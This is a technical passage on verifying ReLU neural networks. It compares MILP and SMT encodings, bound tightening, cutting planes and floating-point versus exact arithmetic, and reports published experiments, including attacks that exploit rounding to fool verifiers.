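| −1000 | 1000 | 500 |
| −1000 | 1 | 0.999 |

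The last row shows that one tight bound is enough to keep the error small. But an encoding with a single $M$ for both bounds has to use $M = 1000$ for that neuron, which allows an output of 500.

Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They replaced each neuron's $l$ and $u$ with $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ was the larger of $-l$ and $u$. Gurobi then explored an average of 1,279 branches per image, up from 1.9. With the original bounds, over 95% of the images needed no branching. The change probably loosened the bounds in later layers too, since Tjeng and colleagues calculated many of them with linear programs that contain the same constraints.

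### The $n$-ReLU sum as a MILP

The example has $n$ inputs between −1 and 1, each with its own ReLU, and the query is whether the outputs can add up to $n + 0.5$. With $-M$ and $M$ as bounds, the triangle limits an undecided neuron to

$$y_i \le \frac{x_i + M}{2} \le \frac{1+M}{2}.$$

If $M = 1$, no output can exceed 1, so the total is at most $n$ and the first linear program proves the property. $M$ must be close to 1, because the proof works only if $M$ is below $1 + 1/n$, which is 1.05 for twenty neurons.

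If $M$ is at least $2n$, a single undecided neuron can reach $n + 0.5$ even if all the others are inactive. The solver therefore cannot prune a branch until it has fixed every neuron's phase, so its search tree has $2^n$ leaves.

For values of $M$ in between, the size of the tree can be calculated too. An active neuron adds at most 1 to the total and an undecided one at most $(1+M)/2$. The solver can therefore prune a branch with $k$ undecided and $b$ inactive neurons as soon as $k(M-1)/2 < b + 0.5$. For twenty neurons, this gives:

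| $M$ | Highest relaxed output per neuron | Leaves of the search tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2,745 |
| 3 | 2 | 17,711 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 373,108 |
| 40 | 20.5 | 1,048,576 |

All of these encodings are exact, so the extra leaves come only from the weaker relaxation.

The leaf counts assume that the solver uses the constraints exactly as written, but MILP solvers first run a presolve step that simplifies the problem and often tightens its bounds. Presolve would probably eliminate the branching in the example, because it can derive $y_i \le 1$, the missing constraint from the previous section, for every neuron. The first linear program then settles the query. Cutting planes could have the same effect.

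This fix works because the problem gives the exact range of each $x_i$. In a deep network, only the inputs have ranges known in advance. The solver has to calculate the ranges of all later neurons, and the quick way to do this produces loose bounds.

### How intervals grow from layer to layer

Interval arithmetic is a quick way to compute bounds. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, it adds up the highest possible value of each term. In the first layer the result is exact, because the network's inputs can vary independently. In later layers, the terms depend on the same inputs, so their highest values may never occur together and the bound may be too high.

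Two layers are enough to show the problem. Let $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0, x),\qquad h_2 = \max(0, x),\qquad p = h_1 - h_2,\qquad y = \max(0, p).$$

The two hidden neurons are identical, so $p$ is always 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately between 0 and 1, so it can only bound $p$ between −1 and 1. But $p$ cannot reach 1, because that would require both $h_1 = 1$, which needs $x = 1$, and $h_2 = 0$, which needs $x \le 0$.

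Each layer computes its bounds from the exaggerated ranges of the layer before it. Suppose every neuron has 50 incoming connections, with weights that average 0.1 in absolute value. The interval for its weighted sum is about five times as wide as the intervals of its inputs. If that interval is centred on 0, the ReLU cuts off the negative half, so the width grows by a factor of 2.5 per layer. After six layers, the intervals are about 240 times as wide as at the start, whether or not the actual values vary more.

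Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, compared methods for bounding the outputs of several trained networks. For a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons and input intervals 0.02 wide, interval arithmetic gave output intervals with an average width of 1,089. A symbolic method reduced this to 1.2, so almost all of the original width was overestimation by interval arithmetic. The symbolic method took 0.092 seconds, compared with 0.058 for interval arithmetic.

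The symbolic method writes each neuron as a linear function of the inputs and adds a new variable for each undecided ReLU. In the two-layer example, it gives

$$h_1 = \tfrac12 x + e_1,\qquad h_2 = \tfrac12 x + e_2,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ lie between 0 and 0.5. The two copies of $\tfrac12 x$ cancel in the subtraction, so $p$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This is half the width that interval arithmetic gives, but it is still not 0, because the method treats $e_1$ and $e_2$ as independent.

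We can also bound each neuron's input by maximising and minimising it with a linear program that contains the triangles of all earlier neurons. In the example, the result is again −0.5 to 0.5. At $x = 0$, the relaxation lets $h_1$ rise to 0.5 while $h_2$ stays at 0. A network with 300 ReLUs requires up to 600 linear programs. Keeping the 0/1 variables would give the exact answer of 0, but each bound would then require solving a MILP. According to *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025), solving these MILPs quickly takes more effort than it saves in the main problem.

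Tjeng and colleagues first compute bounds with interval arithmetic, which is fast, and then use slower linear programs only for neurons whose phase is still undecided. Once the bounds show that a neuron is always active or always inactive, tightening them further would not improve its encoding.

### Undecided phases

If a neuron's lower bound is at least 0, it is always active and the encoding can use $y = x$. If its upper bound is at most 0, it is always inactive and the encoding can use $y = 0$. Neither case needs a 0/1 variable, and the relaxation has no error. Loose bounds therefore enlarge the triangles of neurons that are really undecided, and add triangles for neurons that are in fact always active or always inactive.

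Suppose a neuron's true input range is 0.2 to 0.8, so the neuron is always active. If interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 2, the encoding needs a 0/1 variable for the neuron. At an input of 0.2, the triangle relaxation then allows an output of 0.8 instead of 0.2. This error widens the ranges in the next layer, so more neurons there appear undecided.

Tjeng and colleagues tested this on the digit network by calculating bounds for all possible images rather than only for those close to the image under test. When they ran the same query with these looser bounds, the average number of branches rose from 1.9 to 650.

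The number of undecided neurons also helps to explain why some networks are harder than others. These are averages per image from the same study:

| Network | ReLUs | Undecided | Branches explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained to keep a linear-programming error estimate low | 4,804 | 121 | 1.9 |
| Same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 750 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 4,641 |
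| Residual network for colour photographs | 107,496 | 1,906 | 41 |

The first two networks have the same number of ReLUs, but the second needs almost 400 times as many branches, and the smallest network needs the most. The number of undecided neurons only partly explains this, since the residual network has the most of them but needs few branches. Tjeng and colleagues found that branching also depends on how many wrong classes the bounds can exclude before the search starts. On average, the bounds excluded about seven of the nine wrong classes for the residual network and none for the fully connected one.

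These networks were easier to verify than most because they were trained to be robust to small changes in the input. Tjeng and colleagues believe that such training also makes more neurons stay in one phase throughout the tested range. The ACAS Xu networks were not trained this way.

Branching does not automatically tighten loose bounds. Fixing a phase in an early layer narrows the actual ranges of later neurons, but the constants in their constraints were computed before the split. Unless the solver recalculates these constants in each branch, the later neurons' triangles stay the same size.

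### Stronger constraints for one neuron

The triangle is the best possible relaxation if $x$ can vary freely. In a network, though, $x$ is a weighted sum, and constraints that mention the individual terms can be stronger. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, illustrate this with a neuron that has two inputs between 0 and 1:

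$$y = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1.5).$$

The weighted sum lies between −1.5 and 0.5. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ it is −0.5, so the actual output is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 0.25. The constraint $y \le 0.5\,x_2$ holds for every allowed input and lowers the limit at this point to 0. The triangle cannot include this constraint because its limits on $y$ depend only on the weighted sum, which is the same for every pair of inputs that adds up to 1.

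The triangle relaxation's error grows with the number of inputs. For example, a ReLU neuron might sum 50 inputs, each between −1 and 1. When half of them are 1 and the other half are −1, the sum and the true output are both 0, but the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to 25. The tightest relaxation of this neuron allows only 0 at that point.

Anderson and colleagues derived all the constraints needed for the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU. Let $L_i$ be the value of input $i$ that makes $w_i x_i$ smallest, $U_i$ the value that makes it largest, and $b$ the bias. For every subset $I$ of the inputs, there is one constraint:

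$$y \le \sum_{i \in I} w_i\big(x_i - L_i(1-a)\big) + \Big(b + \sum_{i \notin I} w_i U_i\Big)a.$$

Big-M uses two of the $2^n$ constraints for a neuron with $n$ inputs. An empty $I$ gives $y \le u\,a$, and an $I$ that contains every input gives the other big-M constraint, with the weighted sum in place of $x$. In the two-input example, the subset that contains only $x_2$ gives $y \le x_2 - 0.5a$. Adding this to $y \le 0.5a$ and halving gives $y \le 0.5\,x_2$.

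A neuron with 50 inputs has about $10^{15}$ such constraints, far too many to write down. But the solver can start with big-M and add one of these constraints whenever a solution of the relaxation violates it. To find the most violated constraint, it compares two numbers for each input and includes the input in $I$ if doing so gives the lower limit.

Anderson and colleagues tested this on 100 robustness queries for a small digit network, with a 30-minute limit for each. Gurobi solved none using big-M without cutting planes and 21 with its default cutting planes. The average final gap between the best solution found and the relaxation's bound was 126% without cutting planes, 6% with the default ones and 0.5% with the new constraints.

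On a larger network, stronger constraints were not enough. To rule out a wrong class, the solver has to show that the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is always below 0. The first relaxation gave an average upper bound of 302 on this difference. The new constraints reduced it to 255, and Gurobi's default cuts reduced it to 247. Gurobi added the new constraints in only a few rounds, so the full set might do better, but branching would still have had to close most of the gap.

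### Errors that span several neurons

Even the tightest relaxation of each neuron can leave an error in the network as a whole. In the two-layer example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each have only one input, so the triangle is the tightest relaxation for both, yet it lets $p$ reach 0.5. The constraint $h_1 = h_2$ would remove the error, but a method that handles each neuron separately cannot find it.

Verifiers can also relax several neurons together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that this is still not always enough, even if the relaxation treats all the neurons in a layer together as tightly as possible. In one of their examples, the first layer has two neurons with outputs $v_1$ and $v_2$. These can take the values $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ but never $(1, 1)$. The rest of the network computes

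$$|v_1 - 1| + |v_2 - 1|.$$

The true minimum is 1. But $(1, 1)$ is the midpoint of two values that do occur, so every convex relaxation of the first layer must include it and gives a lower bound of at most 0. This error can be arbitrarily large, depending on the network. Relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not remove the problem.

The tightest relaxation of the whole network would have no such error, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that finding it is no easier than solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues show that dividing the input range into parts and relaxing each one separately can make the result exact, but this is, like branching, a form of case splitting. Better bounds and constraints can therefore greatly reduce branching but cannot always replace it.

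### When M exceeds the solver's precision

As an earlier section showed, a very large $M$ can also lead to wrong answers, because MILP solvers accept nearly whole values for integer variables. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* lists a default tolerance of $10^{-5}$.

In the $n$-ReLU query, such small errors are enough to reverse the answer. Take twenty neurons and $M = 10^6$. The first relaxation can set every input to 1, every output to 1.025 and every $a_i$ to 0.000001025. This satisfies $y_i \le M a_i$, and the outputs add up to the required 20.5, although the real network returns 20 for these inputs. Each $a_i$ is close enough to 0 to count as an integer, so the solver may accept this wrong solution without branching, instead of searching a million leaves. The same error can occur at $M = 2500$ if the $a_i$ are close to 1. With every $x_i$ at 1 and every $a_i$ at 0.99999, which counts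 as 1, the constraint $y_i \le x_i + M(1-a_i)$ allows outputs of 1.025.

Reducing the tolerance to $10^{-9}$ makes these errors smaller, but Gurobi warns that very tight tolerances can also cause precision problems. It recommends using the smallest possible $M$, which requires good bounds. Running each reported violation through the network would expose a false solution, but the query would still be unresolved.

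## Was exact arithmetic to blame for the SMT timeouts?

Gurobi computes in floating point, which rounds each number to about 16 significant digits. SMT solvers usually store every number as an exact fraction to avoid rounding errors. If rounding made a possible combination of phases look contradictory, the solver would add a theory lemma that excludes this combination for the rest of the search, and it could return "unsatisfiable" for a query that has a solution.

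Katz and colleagues partly blame exact arithmetic for the SMT solvers' poor results on the ACAS Xu networks. They estimate exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower than floating point. A large network can require millions of pivots, and each pivot multiplies and divides fractions.

### How the fractions grow

Suppose three neurons each sum the same three inputs, with weights of two decimal places:

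$$
\begin{aligned}
s_1 &= 0.37\,x_1 + 0.83\,x_2 + 0.29\,x_3\\
s_2 &= 0.59\,x_1 - 0.71\,x_2 + 0.47\,x_3\\
s_3 &= 0.43\,x_1 + 0.61\,x_2 - 0.91\,x_3
\end{aligned}
$$

The first pivot solves the top row for $x_1$ and substitutes the result into the other two rows. In the last row, the coefficient of $x_3$ becomes

$$-\frac{91}{100} - \frac{43}{100}\cdot\frac{29}{37} = -\frac{2307}{1850}.$$

The second pivot solves the middle row for $x_2$ and substitutes again, which turns the same coefficient into $-117407/94050$. After two pivots, a two-digit weight has become an eleven-digit fraction, whereas in floating point it would still take 64 bits.

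In general, after simplex has exchanged $k$ variables in this way, each coefficient is a ratio of two determinants of the original weights. A determinant of size $k$ adds up products of $k$ weights, so the number of digits in each fraction grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Networks commonly store weights in single precision, which has 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. With 100 variables exchanged, a numerator could have about 700 decimal digits. Multiplying two such numbers by long multiplication takes about 1,400 machine multiplications, whereas floating point needs one. The solver also has to look for common factors to keep the fractions as short as possible.

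This is a rough upper estimate, since many coefficients in a layered network are zero. The fractions also stop growing eventually, because their size depends on which variables simplex has exchanged, not on the number of pivots. Still, trained weights are a bad case for exact simplex. In the two-neuron example from the first section, by contrast, all weights were 1 or −1, and the coefficients in the table stayed whole numbers.

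### What a slowdown can explain

One extra case split at most doubles the search, so a tenfold slowdown adds as much time as $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ extra splits in the worst case. In the $n$-ReLU example, a solver that produces 10,000 lemmas per second can handle 27 neurons within a four-hour limit. If its arithmetic were ten times faster, it could handle 30. Even at that speed, 40 neurons would take about four months.

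The slowdown may be much larger than tenfold, as the 700-digit numerators suggest. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) compares the two kinds of arithmetic on a different calculation, bounding how strongly each layer can amplify a change in its input. Floating point with a running bound on the rounding error was orders of magnitude faster than exact fractions. But if each split doubles the work, removing even a 1,000-fold slowdown would let a solver handle only about ten more splits in the same time, and removing a millionfold slowdown about twenty.

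A constant factor can still decide whether a particular run finishes in time. Reluplex, which uses floating point, took between 2 and 93 seconds on the eight ACAS Xu queries. It would need about 15 minutes for the hardest query if it were ten times slower, and would still solve seven of the eight within four hours if it were 1,000 times slower. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, so slower arithmetic alone could explain their failure only if it slowed them by a factor far greater than 1,000.

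Running times also vary enormously when the arithmetic stays exact. Yices was far faster than MathSAT on the first ACAS Xu query. In the 2023 tests by Guidotti and colleagues, widening the input range alone made MathSAT about 40,000 times slower on the same network. The slower run may have produced longer fractions, but most of the difference must come from the search.

Gurobi's timeouts in floating point suggest the same, although its poor encoding makes them weaker evidence. Ehlers found more direct evidence by giving Yices additional linear constraints, which made it faster even though its arithmetic was still exact. The next section covers those runs.

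The clearest test would be to run one solver on the same queries twice, once with exact fractions and once with floating point, and count the pivots and splits. Katz and colleagues do not report such a test. On the available evidence, exact arithmetic made each step slower and probably pushed some runs over the time limit, but it does not explain why there were so many steps.

### What floating point gives up

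Reluplex has safeguards against rounding errors. After every 5,000 pivots, it puts its current values into the original equations and measures how far they are off. If the total error exceeds $10^{-6}$, it rebuilds its table from the original equations, using far fewer pivots than it took to reach the current table. Most of the experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards increase confidence in the answers but do not guarantee that they are correct.

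Such errors may be rare in ordinary use, but an attacker can produce them deliberately. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed a network that misleads MIPVerify, the MILP-based verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. One of its neurons adds a large number $\omega$, its negative $-\omega$ and 1, which should give 1. But in double precision $2^{54} + 1$ rounds to $2^{54}$, so if $\omega = 2^{54}$, adding the numbers in the order $\omega + 1 - \omega$ gives 0. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right result. A MILP solver rearranges sums, and its user cannot easily control the order.

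The group tested 500 versions of the network with 17 values of $\omega$ each, using the MILP solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. A violating input existed in every case, and all three solvers missed it each time. Spreading $\omega$ over 20 or 50 layers made the large weights less obvious, and the attack still nearly always worked.

Zombori and colleagues then used the neuron as a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. Since the verifier checked changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a violation existed for every test image. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported violations for only 4.38% of the images, the same percentage as for the original network without the switch.

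An exact solver would calculate the sum correctly and could find this violation. Another defence, which takes less computation, is to change every weight randomly by about one part in a billion. This leaves the accuracy unchanged, but $\omega$ and $-\omega$ no longer cancel. In about half the cases the switch stops working. In a case where it still worked, the verifier found the violation for 98.3% of the test images. The defence is specific to this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

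### Exact proofs about inexact networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited the fact that a proof over the real numbers may not hold for a deployed network that computes in floating point. They left the network unchanged and searched for images that MIPVerify wrongly certifies as robust.

They darkened a certified image until the verifier would only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the image within the permitted distance on which the correct class had the smallest lead. Finally, they added random changes of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per pixel. Changes this small barely affect the exact output, but they alter the rounding errors, which were sometimes large enough to change the classification.

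Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five implementations of the network on CPUs and GPUs. They found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. The count ranged from 8 for the most resistant implementation to 32 for one that used a fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors. Many attempts failed because the verifier timed out, as it often became extremely slow near the limit of what it could certify.

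The search deliberately produced borderline images, so the results do not mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are wrong. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would still not remove the problem. If an image is robust by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic, an exact solver will correctly prove it robust, but rounding in the deployed network can still change the network's answer.

Murray demonstrated this with a certifier that uses exact fractions and is formally proved correct. It calculates how fast the network's scores can change and checks whether the winning class has a large enough lead, without splitting cases. Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only for input changes between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, far too small to matter in practice. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual size of input change.

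Murray added a bias of a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit network and cancelled it in the next layer. This made almost no difference in exact arithmetic but enlarged the rounding errors about a millionfold. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly. The certifier approved 9,549 images, but at least 24 of them had a misclassified image within the permitted distance. The same was true of at least 370 approved images, or 7.9%, for a similarly altered network for colour photographs.

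Murray solves this by calculating separately how far rounding can move the network's outputs, and certifying an image only if the winning class leads by enough to cover this too. A guessed, fixed safety margin would be unreliable because, as Jia and Rinard point out, the network's designer can scale its scores, which scales the errors too.

In principle, an SMT solver could avoid the mismatch by modeling the floating-point operations themselves, but this makes the formula much harder to solve because every addition and multiplication then includes a rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks with neural network code. ESBMC, which translates programs into SMT formulas, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones in its best configuration, but timed out on 539 tasks and ran out of memory on the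 other 211. Another verifier, CBMC, gave up to 375 correct answers, but at least 25 wrong ones in every configuration.

### Searching in floating point and checking exactly

A solver can pivot in floating point as it searches and use exact arithmetic only to check the result. Katz and colleagues suggest this for future versions of Reluplex and cite *Leveraging Linear and Mixed Integer Programming for SMT* (2014), by King, Barrett and Tinelli.

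Running the reported input through the network is enough to check a "satisfiable" answer, but an "unsatisfiable" one requires more evidence. In the two-neuron example, simplex ruled out both neurons being active with the row

$$z = 2x + s_1 - s_2$$

and the bounds $x \le 0$, $s_1 \le 0$, $s_2 \ge 0$ and $z \ge 1.5$. To check this, one only has to confirm that the row follows from the original equations and that the bounds limit $z$ to 0. No search or pivoting is necessary, and it does not matter how the solver found the row. A complete proof contains one such row for every branch that the solver closed.

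Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce proofs of this kind. Its built-in proof checker itself uses floating point, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers have written an exact-arithmetic checker in the programming language Imandra, but it is slower. Checking also takes longer when there are more branches, so this method reduces the time spent on exact arithmetic but not the number of cases.

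For MILP, Jia and Rinard considered replacing Gurobi with an exact solver. In 2020, nobody had studied how fast an exact solver would be on neural networks, and they doubted that it would be fast enough. The bounds on each neuron would also have to be exact, since an exact solver cannot correct errors in the constraints it is given. The proof would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of provided.

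They considered directed rounding more practical. With this method, the solver still uses floating point but rounds every bound outwards, as iSAT3 does. To cover the deployed network, the bounds must also include the network's own rounding errors. The proof then applies only to software and hardware that compute the way the verifier assumed.

Alternatively, one can change the network so that rounding errors disappear. If all weights and neuron outputs are multiples of 1/16, every product of a weight and an output is a multiple of 1/256, and so is every sum of these products. If the accumulated error in a sum is below 1/512, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 restores the exact value. These short weights also let an exact simplex procedure start with shorter fractions. However, each neuron's output has to be rounded to a multiple of 1/16 before the next layer uses it, which adds a step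 function that the solver has to encode with more integer variables or case splits.

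## How much of the failure disappeared when the same solvers were given better bounds?

Four studies that first appeared in 2017 kept the solver and changed the encoding, which helps to show how much each contributed to the timeouts. Three did this only with MILP solvers, while Ehlers also did it with the SMT solver Yices.

### Constraints that hold in every phase

Ehlers added linear constraints to each query that are true whichever phase the neurons are in. For a ReLU, they are the three sides of the triangle between its bounds. The networks also contained max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs $c_1, \dots, c_k$. If $l_i$ is a lower bound on $c_i$, the output $d$ satisfies

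$$d \ge c_i \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad d \le \sum_i c_i - \sum_i l_i + \max_i l_i.$$

Loose lower bounds weaken the upper limit on $d$. Suppose a node has two inputs, both equal to 0.5. The constraint allows an output of up to 0.6 if both lower bounds are 0.4, but up to 1, twice the real value, if they are 0.

Ehlers first computes bounds by interval arithmetic and builds all the constraints from them, then uses linear programming to minimise and maximise the value of each node in turn. This tightens the bounds and therefore the constraints, and the procedure repeats until the bounds hardly change.

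These linear programs also include the query's requirement on the output, so the bounds only have to hold for inputs that might violate the property. The two-neuron network from the first section shows how much this can help. Its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, its hidden neurons are $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$, and its output is $z = h_1 - h_2$. Suppose the query is whether $z$ can reach 0.5. Since $h_2$ is never negative, $h_1$ must be at least 0.5. The upper side of the triangle is $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$, so $x$ must be at least 0. That makes $h_1$ active and $h_2$ inactive, and the solver has no cases left to split. Without the requirement on $z$, the linear programs would leave $x$ between −1 and 1 and both neurons undecided.

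### From last place to first

Ehlers tested the constraints on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs are the vehicles' relative position (two numbers), the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle turns. The inputs feed 40 linear nodes, then a layer of max-pooling nodes with four inputs each, then 19 ReLUs and two output ReLUs.

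For each of 100 examples, Ehlers looked for the largest $\epsilon$ by which all six inputs could change without altering the prediction. The search started with the range from 0 to 0.05 and halved it until it was narrower than 0.002, which takes five queries per example, or 500 in all. Each run used a single thread and had a one-hour limit.

Ehlers plotted the running times for five set-ups. From slowest to fastest, they were:

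| Rank | Solver | Added constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gurobi 7.02 | no |
| 4 | Yices 2.5.2 | no |
| 3 | Yices 2.5.2 | yes |
| 2 | Planet (Ehlers's own solver) | built in |
| 1 | Gurobi 7.02 | yes |

With the constraints, Gurobi moved from last place to first, even though its running times included the time to compute them. Ehlers considered both Gurobi and Yices too slow for practical use without the constraints. Z3 did much worse than Yices, so Ehlers left it out of the plot.

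Gurobi was only slightly faster than Planet on most queries, probably in part because Planet spends most of its time solving linear programs with GLPK, a free solver that is less optimised than Gurobi. Still, Gurobi had no special procedure for ReLUs or max-pooling with or without the constraints, so its poor result without them was mostly due to the encoding.

Yices also became faster, but it remained slower than Planet, which used the same constraints. Ehlers notes that Yices is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it uses exact arithmetic. Another likely reason is that Yices explains conflicts using the method of Dutertre and de Moura, which produces minimal explanations but not necessarily those with the fewest phases.

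For example, suppose a query has two ReLUs whose inputs cannot exceed 1 and whose outputs must add up to at least 2.5. If the formula contains $y_1 \le 1$ and $y_2 \le 1$, these bounds contradict the required total, and the resulting lemma settles the query. But if both neurons are active, the solver can also derive the contradiction from $y_1 = x_1$, $y_2 = x_2$ and the limits on the inputs. That explanation is also minimal, since removing any part of it removes the conflict, but its lemma excludes only one combination of phases. In this case, simplex would find the better explanation before the SAT solver chose any phase. In a network, however, most conflicts depend on some phases, and an explanation can easily include more of them than necessary.

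To find a short explanation, Planet makes all the chosen phases optional and then enforces them step by step until the linear program has no solution. It puts only the enforced phases into the clause. Ehlers found that this made the clauses much shorter, and suspected that the method in SMT solvers, which takes less computation, works poorly when many constraints hold in every phase.

Even with the added constraints, some queries went unsolved. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 48 max-pooling nodes and 18 ReLUs, Ehlers asked for an image whose score for "2" exceeds every other score by at least $\delta$. Planet found such images for $\delta = 20$ in about four minutes and for $\delta = 30$ in 33 minutes. It proved in less than five minutes that none exists for $\delta = 50$. For $\delta = 35$, neither Planet nor Gurobi with the added constraints had an answer after four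 hours. The network was the same each time, so the difficulty came from how close $\delta$ was to the highest margin that the network can produce.

### Fewer branches at the same speed

*Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) reports both the running time and the number of branches for the MILP solver CPLEX 12.7. Running time alone does not show whether better bounds reduce the number of branches or the time per branch.

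The task was to change an image of a digit as little as possible so that a network classified it as a particular wrong digit. For example, the network had to score an altered 0 at least 20% higher as a 5 than as any other digit. Each pixel could change by any amount within the normal range of brightness.

In the basic version, CPLEX worked out its own bounds from the range of the pixels. Fischetti and Jo call such bounds "rather inaccurate". In the improved version, they computed the bounds beforehand, one layer at a time. For each neuron, they solved two small MILPs containing only the earlier layers to find the highest and lowest values of its input. If a MILP took more than five minutes, they stopped it and used the solver's best proven limit, which is looser but still correct.

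They ran both versions on 100 images for each of five networks, with a limit of 300 seconds per run. The table gives the percentage of runs that CPLEX solved to proven optimality, the average number of branches, and the average time, counting runs that hit the limit as 300 seconds.

| ReLUs (layers) | Solved, basic | Solved, improved | Branches, basic | Branches, improved | Time, basic | Time, improved |
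|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (3) | 100% | 100% | 1,903 | 552 | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 48 (6) | 97% | 100% | 77,878 | 11,851 | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 46 (4) | 64% | 100% | 228,632 | 20,309 | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 54 (5) | 24% | 98% | 282,694 | 68,563 | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 70 (5) | 7% | 67% | 193,725 | 76,714 | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

On the network with 46 ReLUs, CPLEX explored about 1,440 branches per second with its own bounds and 1,680 with the improved ones. With the improved bounds, it needed less than a tenth as many branches, which accounts for nearly all of the speed-up. The true reduction in branches is larger, because over a third of the runs with CPLEX's own bounds hit the time limit before finishing. On the network with 70 ReLUs, CPLEX took longer per branch with the improved bounds but still solved many more queries.

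The times exclude computing the bounds. The largest network has 70 neurons, so computing its bounds requires solving up to 140 MILPs, although only a few reached the five-minute limit. Since the bounds hold for every possible image, Fischetti and Jo could compute them once and reuse them for all 100 images. For a single query, computing the bounds could take longer than the time it saves.

The method also soon stopped scaling. Fischetti and Jo report computing times of an hour or more for networks with 104 and 186 ReLUs, fewer than the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. But their queries let the pixels take any value, which makes it hard to prove that a neuron stays in one phase.

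### Bounds for one image

Tjeng and colleagues asked whether a small change to a given image could alter its classification, and computed new bounds for each image. A neuron that is active for some images and inactive for others often has only one possible phase near a particular image.

Removing this restriction or replacing each neuron's two bounds with a single $M$ increased the number of branches, as an earlier section described. The running times show where the extra work arose. All the following runs used Gurobi on the same digit network with 4,804 ReLUs, allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and limited the main search to 1,200 seconds.

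| Version | Computing bounds | Main search | Total | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 0 |
| Linear programs for all bounds, no interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 0 |
| Bounds for all possible images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 0.47% |
| One $M$ per neuron | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 3.0% |

The third row leaves out the 3,593 seconds spent computing the reusable bounds. In the last row, the total time is about 1,300 times that of the full method, and 97% of it went into computing bounds. The looser constraints from a single $M$ probably made the linear programs for later layers harder to solve and left more neurons that needed a linear program. Using a single $M$ also made the main search more than 1,000 times slower.

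Tjeng and colleagues also tested other solvers on the same encoding. The free solvers Cbc and GLPK took an average of 19 and 36 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for Gurobi. GLPK failed to settle almost 4% of the images, so its average understates how much worse it was. Even so, replacing Gurobi with GLPK made the average time only about ten times longer, compared with about 1,300 times longer when Gurobi was given a single $M$ per neuron.

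The full method also worked on much larger networks. Gurobi reached the time limit on only 0.31% of the images for a network with 107,496 ReLUs that classifies colour photographs, but on 16.5% for a digit network with 500 ReLUs. An incomplete verifier by other researchers had found proofs for 372 of the images that Gurobi could not settle on the digit network. An exact encoding therefore does not always prove more than an approximate method when both have limited time.

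To see whether the network itself could be made easier for the solver, Tjeng and colleagues set its smallest weights to zero and scaled up the rest. Removing 80% of the weights into the hidden layer and 25% of those into the output layer reduced timeouts from 16.5% to 3.2%. The error rate on test images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Zero weights make the MILP smaller and narrow the range of its coefficients, which can reduce numerical problems.

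They also compared their MILP method with Reluplex on small digit classifiers that had not been trained for robustness. The task was to find the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer. The MILP method was 100 to 1,000 times faster. The Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so the hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

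### Back to the aircraft networks

Reluplex did better against Gurobi on the networks it was built for. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) ran several solvers on 188 ACAS Xu queries based on the safety properties of Katz and colleagues. Each run had one processor core and a two-hour limit.

In one set-up, Gurobi used the big-M encoding with bounds from Ehlers's linear programs and solved fewer queries than Reluplex, which solved 149 of the 188 (79.26%). Good initial bounds were therefore not enough for Gurobi to match Reluplex on these networks.

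The better bounds did make a difference, though. In a separate comparison, Bunel and colleagues kept Gurobi and the constraints but computed the bounds by interval arithmetic, and Gurobi became much slower on the ACAS Xu queries. Using the better bounds but a single $M$ per neuron also slowed it down, but by less.

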